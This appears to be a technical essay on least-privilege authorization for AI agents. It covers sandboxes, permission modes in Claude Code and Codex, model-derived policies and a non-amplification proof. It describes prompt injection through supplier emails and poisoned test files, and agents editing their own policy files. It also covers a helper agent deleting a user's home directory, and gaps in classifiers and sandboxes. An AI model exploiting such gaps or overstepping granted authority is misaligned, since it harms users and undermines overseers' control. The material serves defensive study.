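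An honest declaration for `pytest` would list everything the process could do. A default-deny gate would then refuse it for almost every agent, because few policies grant that much. The alternative is to reduce what the process can do. Let $S$ be the set of effects that the operating system leaves open to a command and every program it starts. If the operator chooses $S$ to lie within the active authority $P$, then

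$$\mathrm{Eff}(c) \subseteq S \subseteq P \subseteq B,$$

whatever the command's text and whatever the program's code. $S$ has to include effects that the process can cause through other services. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, $S$ included everything the agents could reach through the package service.

### What a command rule has to get right

Rules over command text can still stop an unwanted command before it starts, and they can allow one command while blocking another that needs the same files and network access. To do this reliably, the gate has to parse a command the same way the shell does.

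One shell line can contain several commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of 25 May 2026, an allow rule in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, must match each part of a compound command separately. Permission for `npm test` therefore doesn't cover a second command joined to it with `&&`. CapScope also splits the line and checks every part.

Some programs run another program named in their arguments. Claude Code strips a few simple ones from the command, so it treats `timeout 30 npm test` as `npm test`. It doesn't strip tools such as `devbox run`, which starts a command inside a prepared environment. A rule that permits `devbox run` with any arguments therefore permits every command, and Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command.

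Paths cause similar trouble. The path `invoices/../payroll` starts with the name of the invoices folder but leads to the payroll folder, and a symbolic link is a file that points to another file somewhere else. CapScope resolves both before it compares a path with the permitted folders. Claude Code checks the link $\ell$ and its target $t$. If $A$ is the set of paths that an allow rule covers and $D$ the set that a deny rule covers, the rules apply as follows:

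$$\text{allow if } \ell \in A \text{ and } t \in A, \qquad \text{deny if } \ell \in D \text{ or } t \in D.$$

A mismatch between the two paths can therefore only make Claude Code stricter.

The gate also has to refuse any command it can't parse. In command substitution, the shell runs one command and inserts its output into another, so the final command doesn't exist yet when the gate decides. CapScope rejects every command that uses substitution.

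Rules about arguments are unreliable even when the parser is correct. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the download tool `curl` contact only GitHub. The rule fails to match if the command has an option before the address, or uses `https` where the rule has `http`. A missed match causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule is an allow rule, but lets the command run if it is a deny rule. Rules that match a command's text also can't control what a program does once it is running. According to Anthropic, a rule against reading a file covers the agent's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file.

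Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared several kinds of check on a test set of attacks and ordinary programming calls. Fixed text patterns, which many operators rely on, blocked only 43.9% of the attacks, though they blocked none of the ordinary calls. A small language model acting as judge blocked every attack, but also 98.3% of the ordinary calls. Their own system, which enforces fixed rules on files, processes and connections, blocked 93.9% of attacks they had not tuned it for, and no ordinary calls. They also wrote the test set, and a larger judge might have done better.

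Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, trace such gaps to the level at which the gate works. Conventional systems have several layers where a designer can place a check, while an agent goes almost directly from a request in ordinary language to a tool call. A browser agent's tool call may be a click at some point on the screen, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish a payment from a change of font. They describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the clicks produce. For a shell, the corresponding place to check is the operating system.

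### Limits below the gate

A program can't open a file or a network connection without asking the kernel, the core of the operating system. By then, the shell has expanded every variable and the kernel is resolving every link, so a check there applies to the actual file. Hegelich and colleagues argue that limits belong where paths resolve, processes start and connections open. The limits on a program also apply to any program it starts, so they cover `pytest` and the project code it imports.

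Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind. According to Anthropic's description of 21 October 2026, it confines programs with existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can write to the project's folder and a temporary folder. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host against a list of allowed hosts, which is empty at first. Anthropic states that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

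The sandbox also protects the policy by blocking writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings. If a command could edit those files, the agent could enlarge $P$ by giving itself more permissions. Codex has similar protection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of 7 June 2026, lists folders that stay read-only inside an otherwise writable project, including the one for Codex's configuration.

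A shell needs limits on both file access and network access. A command that can read secrets and reach any server can send the secrets out, and a command that can change any file can alter programs that later run with more access. Anthropic therefore advises operators who loosen one kind of limit to check that they haven't undone the other.

The operating system can't recognize a payment, so if the bank's server is on the list of allowed hosts, the sandbox treats a payment of 4,200 euros and one of 5,200 euros alike. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a secret key and have the proxy insert the real key into requests to chosen hosts. This keeps the key out of the command's reach, but the command can still make requests that use it at those hosts. For the invoice assistant, it is safer to keep the bank off the list, so that payments are possible only through `pay_invoice`,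 where the gate can check the amount and the account.

### Claude Code's defaults

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules. A deny rule from any source overrides an allow rule from any other, much like `forbid` in Cedar. If no rule settles the matter, the result depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026 describes these modes among others:

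| Mode | What happens to most shell commands that no rule settles |
|---|---|
| Manual | the user decides |
| Auto | a second model, the classifier, decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses them |
| `bypassPermissions` | they run |

Only `dontAsk` is strictly default-deny, and it still lets the agent read project files and run commands that Claude Code recognizes as read-only. Runs without a user present start in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another. They also deny by default, because they refuse calls that would need approval.

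Interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode. Claude Code approves edits to ordinary files in the project's folder without consulting the classifier. The classifier reviews most other actions, and by default it blocks:

- downloading code and running it at once
- sending sensitive data to outside servers
- deploying to production systems
- overwriting the history of a shared code repository
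- irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

It lets the agent install software the project already lists, send read-only web requests, and push code to the repository it is working in, unless the content breaks another rule.

Auto mode also sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule for every command that starts with `python`. A narrow rule such as `npm test` stays in force, although the tests also run project code. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it leaves out the results of tool calls, so text in a hostile web page can't influence the classifier directly. If Anthropic's server is responsible for the review but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

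The sandbox is off by default as of 21 October 2026, so a command that the classifier approves runs with the user's full rights. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files with passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to those files.

Two further defaults weaken the sandbox. If it can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose rerunning it outside, and a matching allow rule approves this without a prompt. The sandbox fails closed only if an administrator turns off both defaults, so that Claude Code exits when the sandbox is unavailable and never reruns a command outside it.

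The sandbox and the permission rules also cover different tools. The University of Vermont, in undated guidance for its staff and students, warns that a control on one kind of tool doesn't automatically cover the other. If an operator blocks access to a file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't read it, but the agent's built-in reading tool can.

Sub-agents, Claude Code's name for helper agents, use the sandbox configuration of the session that started them. In auto mode, as of 24 November 2026, the classifier reviews the task before a sub-agent starts, checks its actions by the same rules as the parent's, and reviews its work at the end. A sub-agent can't choose a looser mode for itself. According to an undated Anthropic developer page, sub-agents also inherit `bypassPermissions` from a parent that has it.

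Inheriting tools this way satisfies no-amplification but doesn't narrow the sub-agent's permissions. A sub-agent that only needs to run tests can also edit the source unless the developer restricts its tools.

### Codex's defaults

Codex had the opposite defaults in OpenAI's documentation of 7 June 2026. On the user's own machine, its sandbox was on and network access for commands was off. For a folder under version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, the recommended preset let Codex read files, make edits and run commands inside the workspace without asking. Codex needed approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that used the network. For a folder without version control, the recommended setting was read-only access.

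Codex's approval setting is separate from its sandbox. A user can tell Codex never to ask for approval and still keep the sandbox on, so that Codex has to work within the sandbox's limits. In an undated guide, OpenAI defines full access as running with no sandbox and no approvals. Users can also write rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI often prefers such rules to widening the sandbox.

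By default, the user answers approval requests. Users can instead send eligible requests to a reviewer agent, which sees only actions that need approval, not those that stay inside the sandbox. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

| | Claude Code | Codex, local |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 21 October and 24 November 2026 | 7 June 2026 |
| Sandbox for commands | off | on |
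| Default reviewer | classifier | user |
| Network access for commands | open if the classifier or a rule allows the command | closed until the user approves |
| Sub-agents | same sandbox settings; same checks in auto mode | no separate rule in *Agent approvals & security* |

The last entry for Codex matters because of the helper agent that deleted most of a user's home directory in July 2026. Codex's network limits apply to programs that a command starts, but a helper agent isn't simply one of those programs, so an operator should test what a helper can do before relying on the parent agent's settings.

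The cloud version of Codex runs each task in two phases. During setup, the container (an isolated environment with its own files) can use the network to install software and can read the secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. $P$ therefore shrinks before the model reads anything from the project.

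### Effects on prompts and completed work

A sandbox should reduce the number of prompts, because a user has less reason to review a command whose effects the operating system already limits. Claude Code has a setting that runs sandboxed commands without asking, and turning on the sandbox normally turns it on too. But the figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measure the classifier, so they don't show how many prompts a sandbox saves.

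Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users may already have had more work that suits an agent, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal.

The classifier's errors show why it can't replace an operating-system limit. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, tested the classifier with artificial attacks for Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to find failures, so the miss rate in ordinary use should differ.

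Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from Trajectory Labs, using the versions of both products available on 17 July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer. Most of that difference probably comes from the reviewer. Codex's sandbox is normally on when the reviewer is in use, but the agents worked through browser tools that the test company had supplied, and a sandbox around shell commands wouldn't cover those.

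Sandboxes also prevent some legitimate work. According to Anthropic, the container tool Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to an allowed host. Users can exempt such commands, but an exempted command runs with the user's full rights. An exemption for a script in the project's folder is especially broad because the agent can edit the script before running it.

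### A disposable machine or many fine rules

Some developers prefer to give up on command rules and run the agent in a container or virtual machine with a copy of the project. They let it do anything there, keep the result and delete the rest. Both companies allow for this. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments such as containers, and OpenAI suggests full access inside a container if the container is the intended boundary.

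With this approach, the operator specifies a few folders and hosts instead of hundreds of commands, and the gate doesn't have to predict what a script will do. The agent can install software and retry failed steps without asking for approval, and if it deletes the wrong folder, only a copy is lost.

Fine-grained rules also tend to become coarse in practice. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It counts 5% whose rules allowed any command and another 43% whose rules allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Users who approve 97% of prompts may well write such rules to avoid further prompts. A container with no network access would restrict these users' agents far more than the users' rules do.

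But deleting a container doesn't undo anything that has already left it. OpenAI warns that when Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted projects. The agent's code also has to leave the container to be used, and if a developer merges it into the real project without reviewing it, it will later run somewhere with more rights.

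A shared container also gives every agent inside it the same authority. In the CapScope experiment, one policy for all agents allowed far more attacks than separate grants did. A container could stop a poisoned test file from reaching the rest of the computer, but it wouldn't stop the runner from planting the attacker's key in the source code the developer will keep.

So the better choice depends on whether the effects stay inside the container. Broad rights are acceptable for work on a copy that the operator can inspect and discard, if the container holds no secrets and has no open route out. Calls with effects outside the container still need precise rules. According to an undated account, OpenAI's own use of Codex requires the sandbox, blocks some network destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one.

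For the invoice assistant, the harness could start a container for each reconciliation, copy in the month's bank statements and invoices, and block network access. The assistant could run any script there and return a table of unpaid invoices. `pay_invoice` would stay outside the container, behind the gate. A faulty script might then produce a wrong amount, but it couldn't make a payment or raise the limit.

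This arrangement would also help with data labels, which ChainCaps lost track of when shell commands moved data to places it did not monitor. The harness can treat the whole container as one tool and every file in it as an input to the result, so the output gets at most the intersection of the files' budgets.

If the shell's environment contains only invoices and bank statements, and both may go to the accountant, the assistant could still send the accountant the table. If somebody also copies in the payroll file, the accountant is no longer an allowed recipient, even if no script ever opens that file.

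## Who decides what an agent is allowed to do?

Default-deny and no-amplification enforce limits that somebody has already chosen, so a mistake in those limits weakens the protection. If the head of accounts enters a payment limit of 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, the gate will correctly allow a payment of 48,000.

An operator can write a fixed policy in advance, a model can derive a policy from each request, or a person can approve calls one at a time. Many systems combine these.

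### One request, two mistakes

Suppose a clerk writes, "Pay this week's invoice from Brandt and tell Ben when it's done." Brandt is an approved supplier, Ben is a colleague, and the invoice is a PDF in the invoices folder. Before the assistant reads any mail, a model turns the request into a policy for this one task. The gate then allows only what both this policy and the original grant from the head of accounts permit:

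| Action | What the request needs | What the model proposes | What the gate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | this week's messages from Brandt | this week's messages from Brandt | this week's messages from Brandt |
| Read files | Brandt's invoice | nothing | nothing |
| Pay | Brandt, once | any approved supplier | any approved supplier, up to 5,000 euros per payment |
| Send mail | Ben | Ben and Brandt | Ben |

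The model assumed that the invoice was in the text of Brandt's message, so it left out the permission to read the file. This is an under-grant. It also made the payment permission too broad, which is an over-grant. If $N$ is the set of effects the request needs and $P$ the active authority, the two errors are

$$N \setminus P \quad \text{(under-grant)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \setminus N \quad \text{(over-grant)}.$$

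The clerk will soon notice the missing permission, because the assistant can't open the invoice, but probably nobody will notice the extra one, because the task can finish normally with it. If Brandt's message contains a hidden instruction to pay another approved supplier, though, the gate will allow that payment. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same asymmetry in file permissions.

### Policies written in advance

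People can review a fixed policy before anyone uses it, and an email from a supplier can't change it. Suresh and Gao wrote detailed policies of this kind for their AgentDojo tests. For each tool, they listed the action, the resource and the kinds of task that justify using it. They also specified what the agent must look up before it changes anything, and which permissions it must never hold at the same time. They froze the policies before the tests and used the same ones with and without attacks.

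However, they wrote these policies with descriptions of the test tasks in front of them. An operator has to write a policy before users make their requests, so a fixed policy usually has to be broad enough for all of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, give the example of a skill that analyzes a code repository and sends the report to an outside service. Sending the report is fine if the user asked for that, but not if they wanted a local summary. They analyzed 68,312 published skills and found 8,328 with suspicious actions, which they then tested under generated requests. In 6,590 skills, the tests confirmed at least one action that was either unauthorized or unnecessary for the request.

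Users also want different limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. This is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too permissive for someone who never wants to share their passport details.

People make mistakes in fixed policies too, as the naive manifests in the ChainCaps tests showed. One way to find unnecessary permissions is to remove them and see whether anything breaks. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that coding agents read in a repository, which can mislead an agent into asking for too much access. The system removes one requested permission, builds a sandbox without it and runs the task again. If the results pass the functional tests both with and without the permission, the task didn't need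 it. An operator could test the invoice assistant like this on a copy of the payment system. But a permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for another, so the test can't show that a general policy is too broad.

### Policies derived from the request

A policy for a single request can be much narrower. If a model writes the policy before any model reads untrusted data, an instruction hidden in that data can't influence it. CapScope sets its ceiling this way.

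*Contextual Agent Security* (January 2025) introduced Conseca, which gives a model the user's request, the tool documentation and some trusted context. For the invoice assistant, that context might include the staff list. The model writes a policy, and ordinary code checks each proposed action against it. If the code refuses an action, it returns a reason, so the agent can try something else or ask the user.

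*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025) describes a similar design. A model writes rules about tools and their arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. A user's request may not contain enough information for a complete policy. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy can permit only a search for that email, because the request doesn't include the tasks. The model proposes updates as the agent gets more information, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each update would widen the policy. Narrower policies take effect immediately, but wider ones need approval, as 6% of updates did on AgentDojo.

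On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another set of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that reviews the system, points out that Progent's guarantees still depend on correct and complete policies.

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, presented in December 2025, replaces the model's choice of permissions with a calculation. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into OAuth scopes, which are bundles of permissions that a user can grant to an outside program. The agent submits a plan that lists the tools it wants to use. If $T$ is this list, and each scope $g$ covers the tools $\mathrm{Tools}(g)$ and has a cost $w(g)$ that reflects how sensitive it is, MiniScope in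 outline solves

$$\min_{G} \sum_{g \in G} w(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad T \subseteq \bigcup_{g \in G} \mathrm{Tools}(g).$$

The user then approves or rejects the scopes in $G$ that they haven't already granted.

The calculation is exact, but the plan still comes from an untrusted model. If the plan wrongly includes deleting mail, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allows the deletion, and only the user can stop it. Scopes are also coarse, and one for sending mail usually covers every recipient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't directly prevent extra calls within an approved scope.

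There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. If Brandt's invoice is in both the inbox and the folder, the assistant could use either permission, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such choices through its costs, without discussing whether there is only one best answer. Whoever sets those costs therefore decides part of the policy.

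Another gap is that a policy written before anyone opens Brandt's invoice can't state the amount. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, manuscript, November 2026) lets a permission specify where an argument has to come from instead, so the policy could require the amount to come from Brandt's invoice and the account number from the supplier list. An isolated model writes these permissions from the request and the operator's own descriptions of the tools.

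A monitor without a language model then enforces them. It uses a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can happen only when the required tokens are in place. The clerk's request creates a token for one payment to Brandt, and the payment uses it up. Text from a supplier's mail can provide data but can't create a token, so it can't authorize a payment to someone else or a second payment to Brandt.

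With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 2.0 percentage points. In a measured subset, runs took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. If the policy lacks a permission that the agent needs, another isolated model can add it during the task, so a model's mistake can still expand what the agent is allowed to do.

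These benchmark results don't measure how closely the policies fit the requests. An unnecessary permission raises the attack success rate only if one of the test attacks uses it. The policy for Brandt's invoice would pass a test in which the attacker asks for a payment to an unlisted account, even though it allows payments to every supplier on the list.

The request can also contain untrusted text. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's intentions but not the whole prompt, because people paste in text from web pages and messages. If the clerk pastes Brandt's mail into the request, the model that writes the policy may read a hidden instruction in it before the policy exists.

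### How accurately models assign permissions

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks. For each task, a model has to specify which files the agent may read, write or run. Human reviewers checked the permissions that count as correct, and programs test whether the agent can finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

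Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and also granted access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files. An operator therefore can't correct the errors just by telling the model to be more cautious or more generous. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that broke the task.

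Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry for a reason to keep it. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it lowered attack success for every model tested.

Models also assign permissions when they delegate. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) measured the precision of these grants, which is the share of the granted permissions that the helper actually needed. The paper trained a Qwen model on examples that recorded which tools and files each step required, and compared it with the original and with a copy trained on ToolMind, a general collection of tool-use examples:

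| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Precision for tools | Precision for files and folders | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Trained on permissions | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Trained on ToolMind | 42.3% | 24.1% | 46.5% |

Training on general tool use made the grants less precise, even though the model completed slightly more tasks. This is plausible because a helper with too much access usually still finishes its work, so a model doesn't learn to grant less from successful examples. Even after training on permissions, about 40% of the granted access to files and folders was unnecessary. However, precision measures only unnecessary access. A larger model might also do better.

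Evidence from other tests is also mixed. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest set of scopes, commercial models found it in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. A model-written policy may therefore be useful as a first draft, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only limit.

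### Proposals that can only narrow

The simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed policy as the upper limit and let the model only remove permissions. If $B$ is the operator's fixed policy and $M$ the model's proposal, the gate uses

$$P = B \cap M \subseteq B.$$

This holds for every $M$, even one that an attacker has written.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this through "intent certificates", short-lived records of what the current request justifies. The gateway creates each certificate from the user's own message, and attachments, web pages and earlier answers from the model can't add to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to create an entry for yesterday with an amount of 23.50, the certificate allows the agent to draft one entry for that date and approximately that amount. If the model proposes 2,350, the gateway refuses or asks the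 user to clarify, even though the agent's credentials would allow the larger amount.

According to Zhu and Wang, the intersection guarantees that an agent's actions stay within the fixed policy, but keeping them within the request also requires an accurate certificate. In 306 trials with real models, the system carried out no unsafe actions. However, it accepted an action that went beyond the request in 9–27% of the relevant cases. All of these actions stopped at the draft stage, where a person could review them. A stricter procedure eliminated them, but the agents then completed substantially less work.

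*RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a system for running third-party skills that also accepts only proposals that tighten an existing grant. Before a skill runs, a model proposes a "ticket" that states who may receive data, what the data may contain and how much the skill may send. The host, the trusted software that runs the skill, rejects any ticket that goes beyond the operator's grant and tests the others with sample messages. A ticket must allow a valid delivery to the right recipient, and refuse both an invalid delivery and a delivery to anyone else. These tests can catch tickets that allow too little as well as those that allow too much.

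In the experiments, no harmful message got past the tickets and no harmless skill failed because of them. A fixed list of permitted recipients let 75.0% of the attacks through, partly because a malicious skill can send stolen data to the same recipient as the legitimate report. These results are weak evidence about how well models write policies, because in every task a trusted description already specified the recipient, the valid content and the permitted amount. The model only had to connect these requirements to lines in the skill's instructions.

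If no ticket passes the tests, RuntimeTickets uses the operator's full grant and reports this. The skill can never exceed that grant, but it gets more access when narrowing fails than it would with a successful ticket. This fallback never occurred in the study. For payments, it would be safer to stop and ask the clerk.

Narrowing limits the harm from over-grants, because any excess must lie within $B \setminus N$. In the example, the worst Brandt's message could cause is a set of payments to approved suppliers, each within the 5,000 euro limit. The intersection doesn't help with under-grants. The head of accounts had permitted the assistant to read the invoices folder, but the assistant lost that permission because the model left it out.

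### Should a model shape the policy at all?

Some security researchers want to keep models out of these decisions entirely. Zhu and colleagues argue that asking a model in ordinary language to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will, and that better training doesn't remove the risk of errors or new attacks. Mellafe Zuvic's objection that model-written permissions are circular supports the same conclusion. Hegelich and colleagues want the component that enforces limits on a coding agent to work without asking a language model whether something looks dangerous.

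*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents a design close to this position. People label each tool's risk in advance, and where two labels seem possible, they choose the higher one. The system then hides a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded the authorization it requires. For example, the email-sending tool appears only after the user or a verification tool has confirmed the recipient. A model's summary of an email can't count as confirmation. When Iyer and Babu deliberately let injected text forge the confirmation, the defense failed.

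The case against model-written policies is strong when the model's policy is the only limit on the agent. Gao and colleagues classify Conseca as a system with no outer set of permissions that its policies can narrow but not widen. If Conseca's model wrongly permits payments to any account, there may be no other rule that forbids them.

The objection is much weaker when the model can only narrow permissions. If both designs use the same $B$, every call that passes the gate with narrowing would also have passed it without narrowing, so a hijacked model can't make the gate more permissive than the fixed policy alone. If the model narrows permissions correctly even some of the time, an attacker has fewer options. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) takes a middle position of this kind for coding agents. It recommends that explicit constraints determine an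 agent's authority, whatever someone has persuaded the model to do, but also that permissions follow from the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test can't change how the company releases its software.

A model can still block legitimate work by removing too many permissions, as with Brandt's invoice. Operators may also become careless about choosing $B$ because the model's policies usually keep payments small. They should choose $B$ as if no model would narrow it. With that precaution, it seems worthwhile to let a model remove permissions, but not to let it add them on its own.

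### Do people still judge the prompts they see?

A person who approves individual calls has more information than someone who writes a policy in advance. The clerk can see the amount and the recipient, and may know that Brandt delivered only half the order. But the clerk has to read every approval prompt carefully, and agents can produce a lot of them.

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval so often that it took users a lot of effort, or to use an automatic reviewer that users couldn't inspect or control very well. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action under a permission policy, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser it controls.

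The research proposals have a different weakness. Twelve of the 21 try to reduce the user's effort. Of these, five enforce their policies deterministically and two define them formally, but none does both.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts before the company introduced auto mode. This rate alone doesn't establish whether users had stopped reading the prompts. If 7% of the proposed calls were bad, a perfectly careful user would accept 93%, but so would a user who refused 7% of the prompts at random. Telling them apart would require mixing known bad calls into ordinary work and measuring how many of those calls users approve.

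There are still good reasons to suspect fatigue. Michael and Roesner cite research on other permission systems in which people often granted too much when prompted too often. Even if every answer was correct, 93 of every 100 interruptions changed nothing, which gives users little reason to keep paying attention. Zhu and Wang warn that an attacker could exploit this by making the agent produce many plausible drafts until the reviewers are tired.

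Some designs rely on user approval more than they appear to. PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives precise permissions from the user's request, but when it "blocks" a call, it opens a permission dialog. Its tests show how well it detects calls outside the request, but the user can still approve those calls. MiniScope asks less often because it remembers earlier approvals. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The simulation can't show whether real people would read those prompts.

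Replacing the person with a model means fewer prompts, but it makes the decision subject to a model's errors again. Anthropic's classifier initially missed 17% of 52 selected actions in which an agent had overstepped. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether model reviewers follow the stated authorization. In one set of 1,215 requests, the small model Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. In a separate set of 160, two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes, while another approved 72 of 80 forbidden requests because it was built to detect harmful content rather than missing permission. Requiring several reviewers to agree catches more bad calls, but each additional reviewer can also block legitimate ones.

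### Refusals that lead to broader permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability calls for protection that people find easy to use correctly. A policy that refuses too much is hard to use, and users may look for a way around it. With an agent, they can often do that by changing a single setting. Suppose the model that writes task policies keeps leaving out access to the invoices folder. After the tenth failed payment, the head of accounts might turn off the task policies for good. The assistant could then pay any approved supplier, whatever the clerk had asked for.

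Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge least-privilege systems by wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company policies. The agents received no explanation of the restrictions and encountered them only as errors. The effects on performance and cost varied by model, so an operator who changes models should check again whether the policy is workable.

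It also helps to set strict permissions where mistakes do more harm and looser ones elsewhere. The head of accounts could let the assistant read the invoices folder for every payment task, so that a model can't leave this permission out. The model would narrow only which suppliers the assistant may pay and whom it may write to. If the request names one supplier, ordinary code could check that the proposed policy names only that supplier, and prompt the clerk if it doesn't. The clerk would then see one question about Brandt before the task starts, instead of a prompt for every file the assistant opens.

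## May an agent's authority grow after the task has begun?

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoices, and one is from Keller, a printing firm the company has never used. The invoice, for 800 euros, is genuine, but Keller isn't on the list of approved suppliers. If the grant stays as it was when the task began, the gate blocks the payment.

If the harness instead widened the grant whenever the assistant reported that it needed more, an attacker could get it widened too. The assistant would explain that the clerk wants every invoice paid and that one supplier is new, and the gate would add Keller's account. A forged invoice would lead the assistant to give the same explanation. As Zhang and Zhang point out, an agent's needs follow from its own state and plan, so an attacker who changes the plan also changes the needs.

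### A ceiling with room underneath

Zhang and Zhang avoid both problems by letting authority change within a fixed limit. The grant sets the base authority $B$, which they call the ceiling, and makes only part of it active at first. The active authority $P$ can shrink freely but can grow only with the evidence the grant requires. A swap counts as growth, so the assistant can't swap access to one folder for access to another without evidence.

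The head of accounts could use this to prepare for new suppliers. The ceiling might include first payments of up to 1,000 euros to unlisted suppliers, inactive until the gate has the required evidence. That evidence might be a record that someone in purchasing has phoned the supplier and confirmed the account number. Once purchasing records this for Keller, the gate activates one payment to that account. If Keller had billed 6,000 euros, the payment would exceed the ceiling even with confirmation, and the head of accounts would have to issue a new grant.

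If the agent or its task changes in a way the grant doesn't list, the gate suspends the grant before the next protected call, and the user has to decide whether to renew it.

### How the proof works

Suppose users issue grants with ceilings $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ during a run. The non-amplification theorem states that every protected effect of the run lies in

$$B_1 \cup \cdots \cup B_n,$$

however often the agent changes. The proof is an induction on the number of calls the gate allows. Before the first call there are no protected effects. For each further call, the proof uses these assumptions:

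| Step | Assumption | How the invoice assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The effects come from a call that the gate allowed | Complete mediation | A script contacts the bank directly |
| The gate applied the intended rules | Correct checks, and a gate the agent can't modify | The assistant edits the policy file |
| One grant covers all the call's effects | Each call counts against a single grant | The gate merges the accounts and purchasing grants |
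| The gate's estimate covers everything the agent can now do | An accurate or overcautious view of the agent | `pay_invoice` starts mailing receipts |
| The active authority lies under a user's ceiling | Intersection with $B$, and delegation that only narrows | A helper may write to anyone |

Let $A$ be everything the agent can now bring about through permitted calls, and $\hat{A}$ the gate's estimate of it. For an allowed call $c$ under a grant with ceiling $B$, the steps give

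$$\mathrm{Eff}(c) \subseteq A \subseteq \hat{A} \subseteq P \subseteq B,$$

so the call adds nothing outside the union of the ceilings.

The link $A \subseteq \hat{A}$ is the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang describe a case where a coding agent's harness loads a new network service without notifying the gate. The agent then runs its permitted tests, and the test runner sends the output to the new server. The gate applies its rules correctly, but to outdated information about the agent. Every further test run adds an effect outside the ceiling, and strengthening the other assumptions doesn't prevent this. When an agent has a shell, no method can compute $A$ exactly, so the gate has to overestimate it and will refuse some harmless calls.

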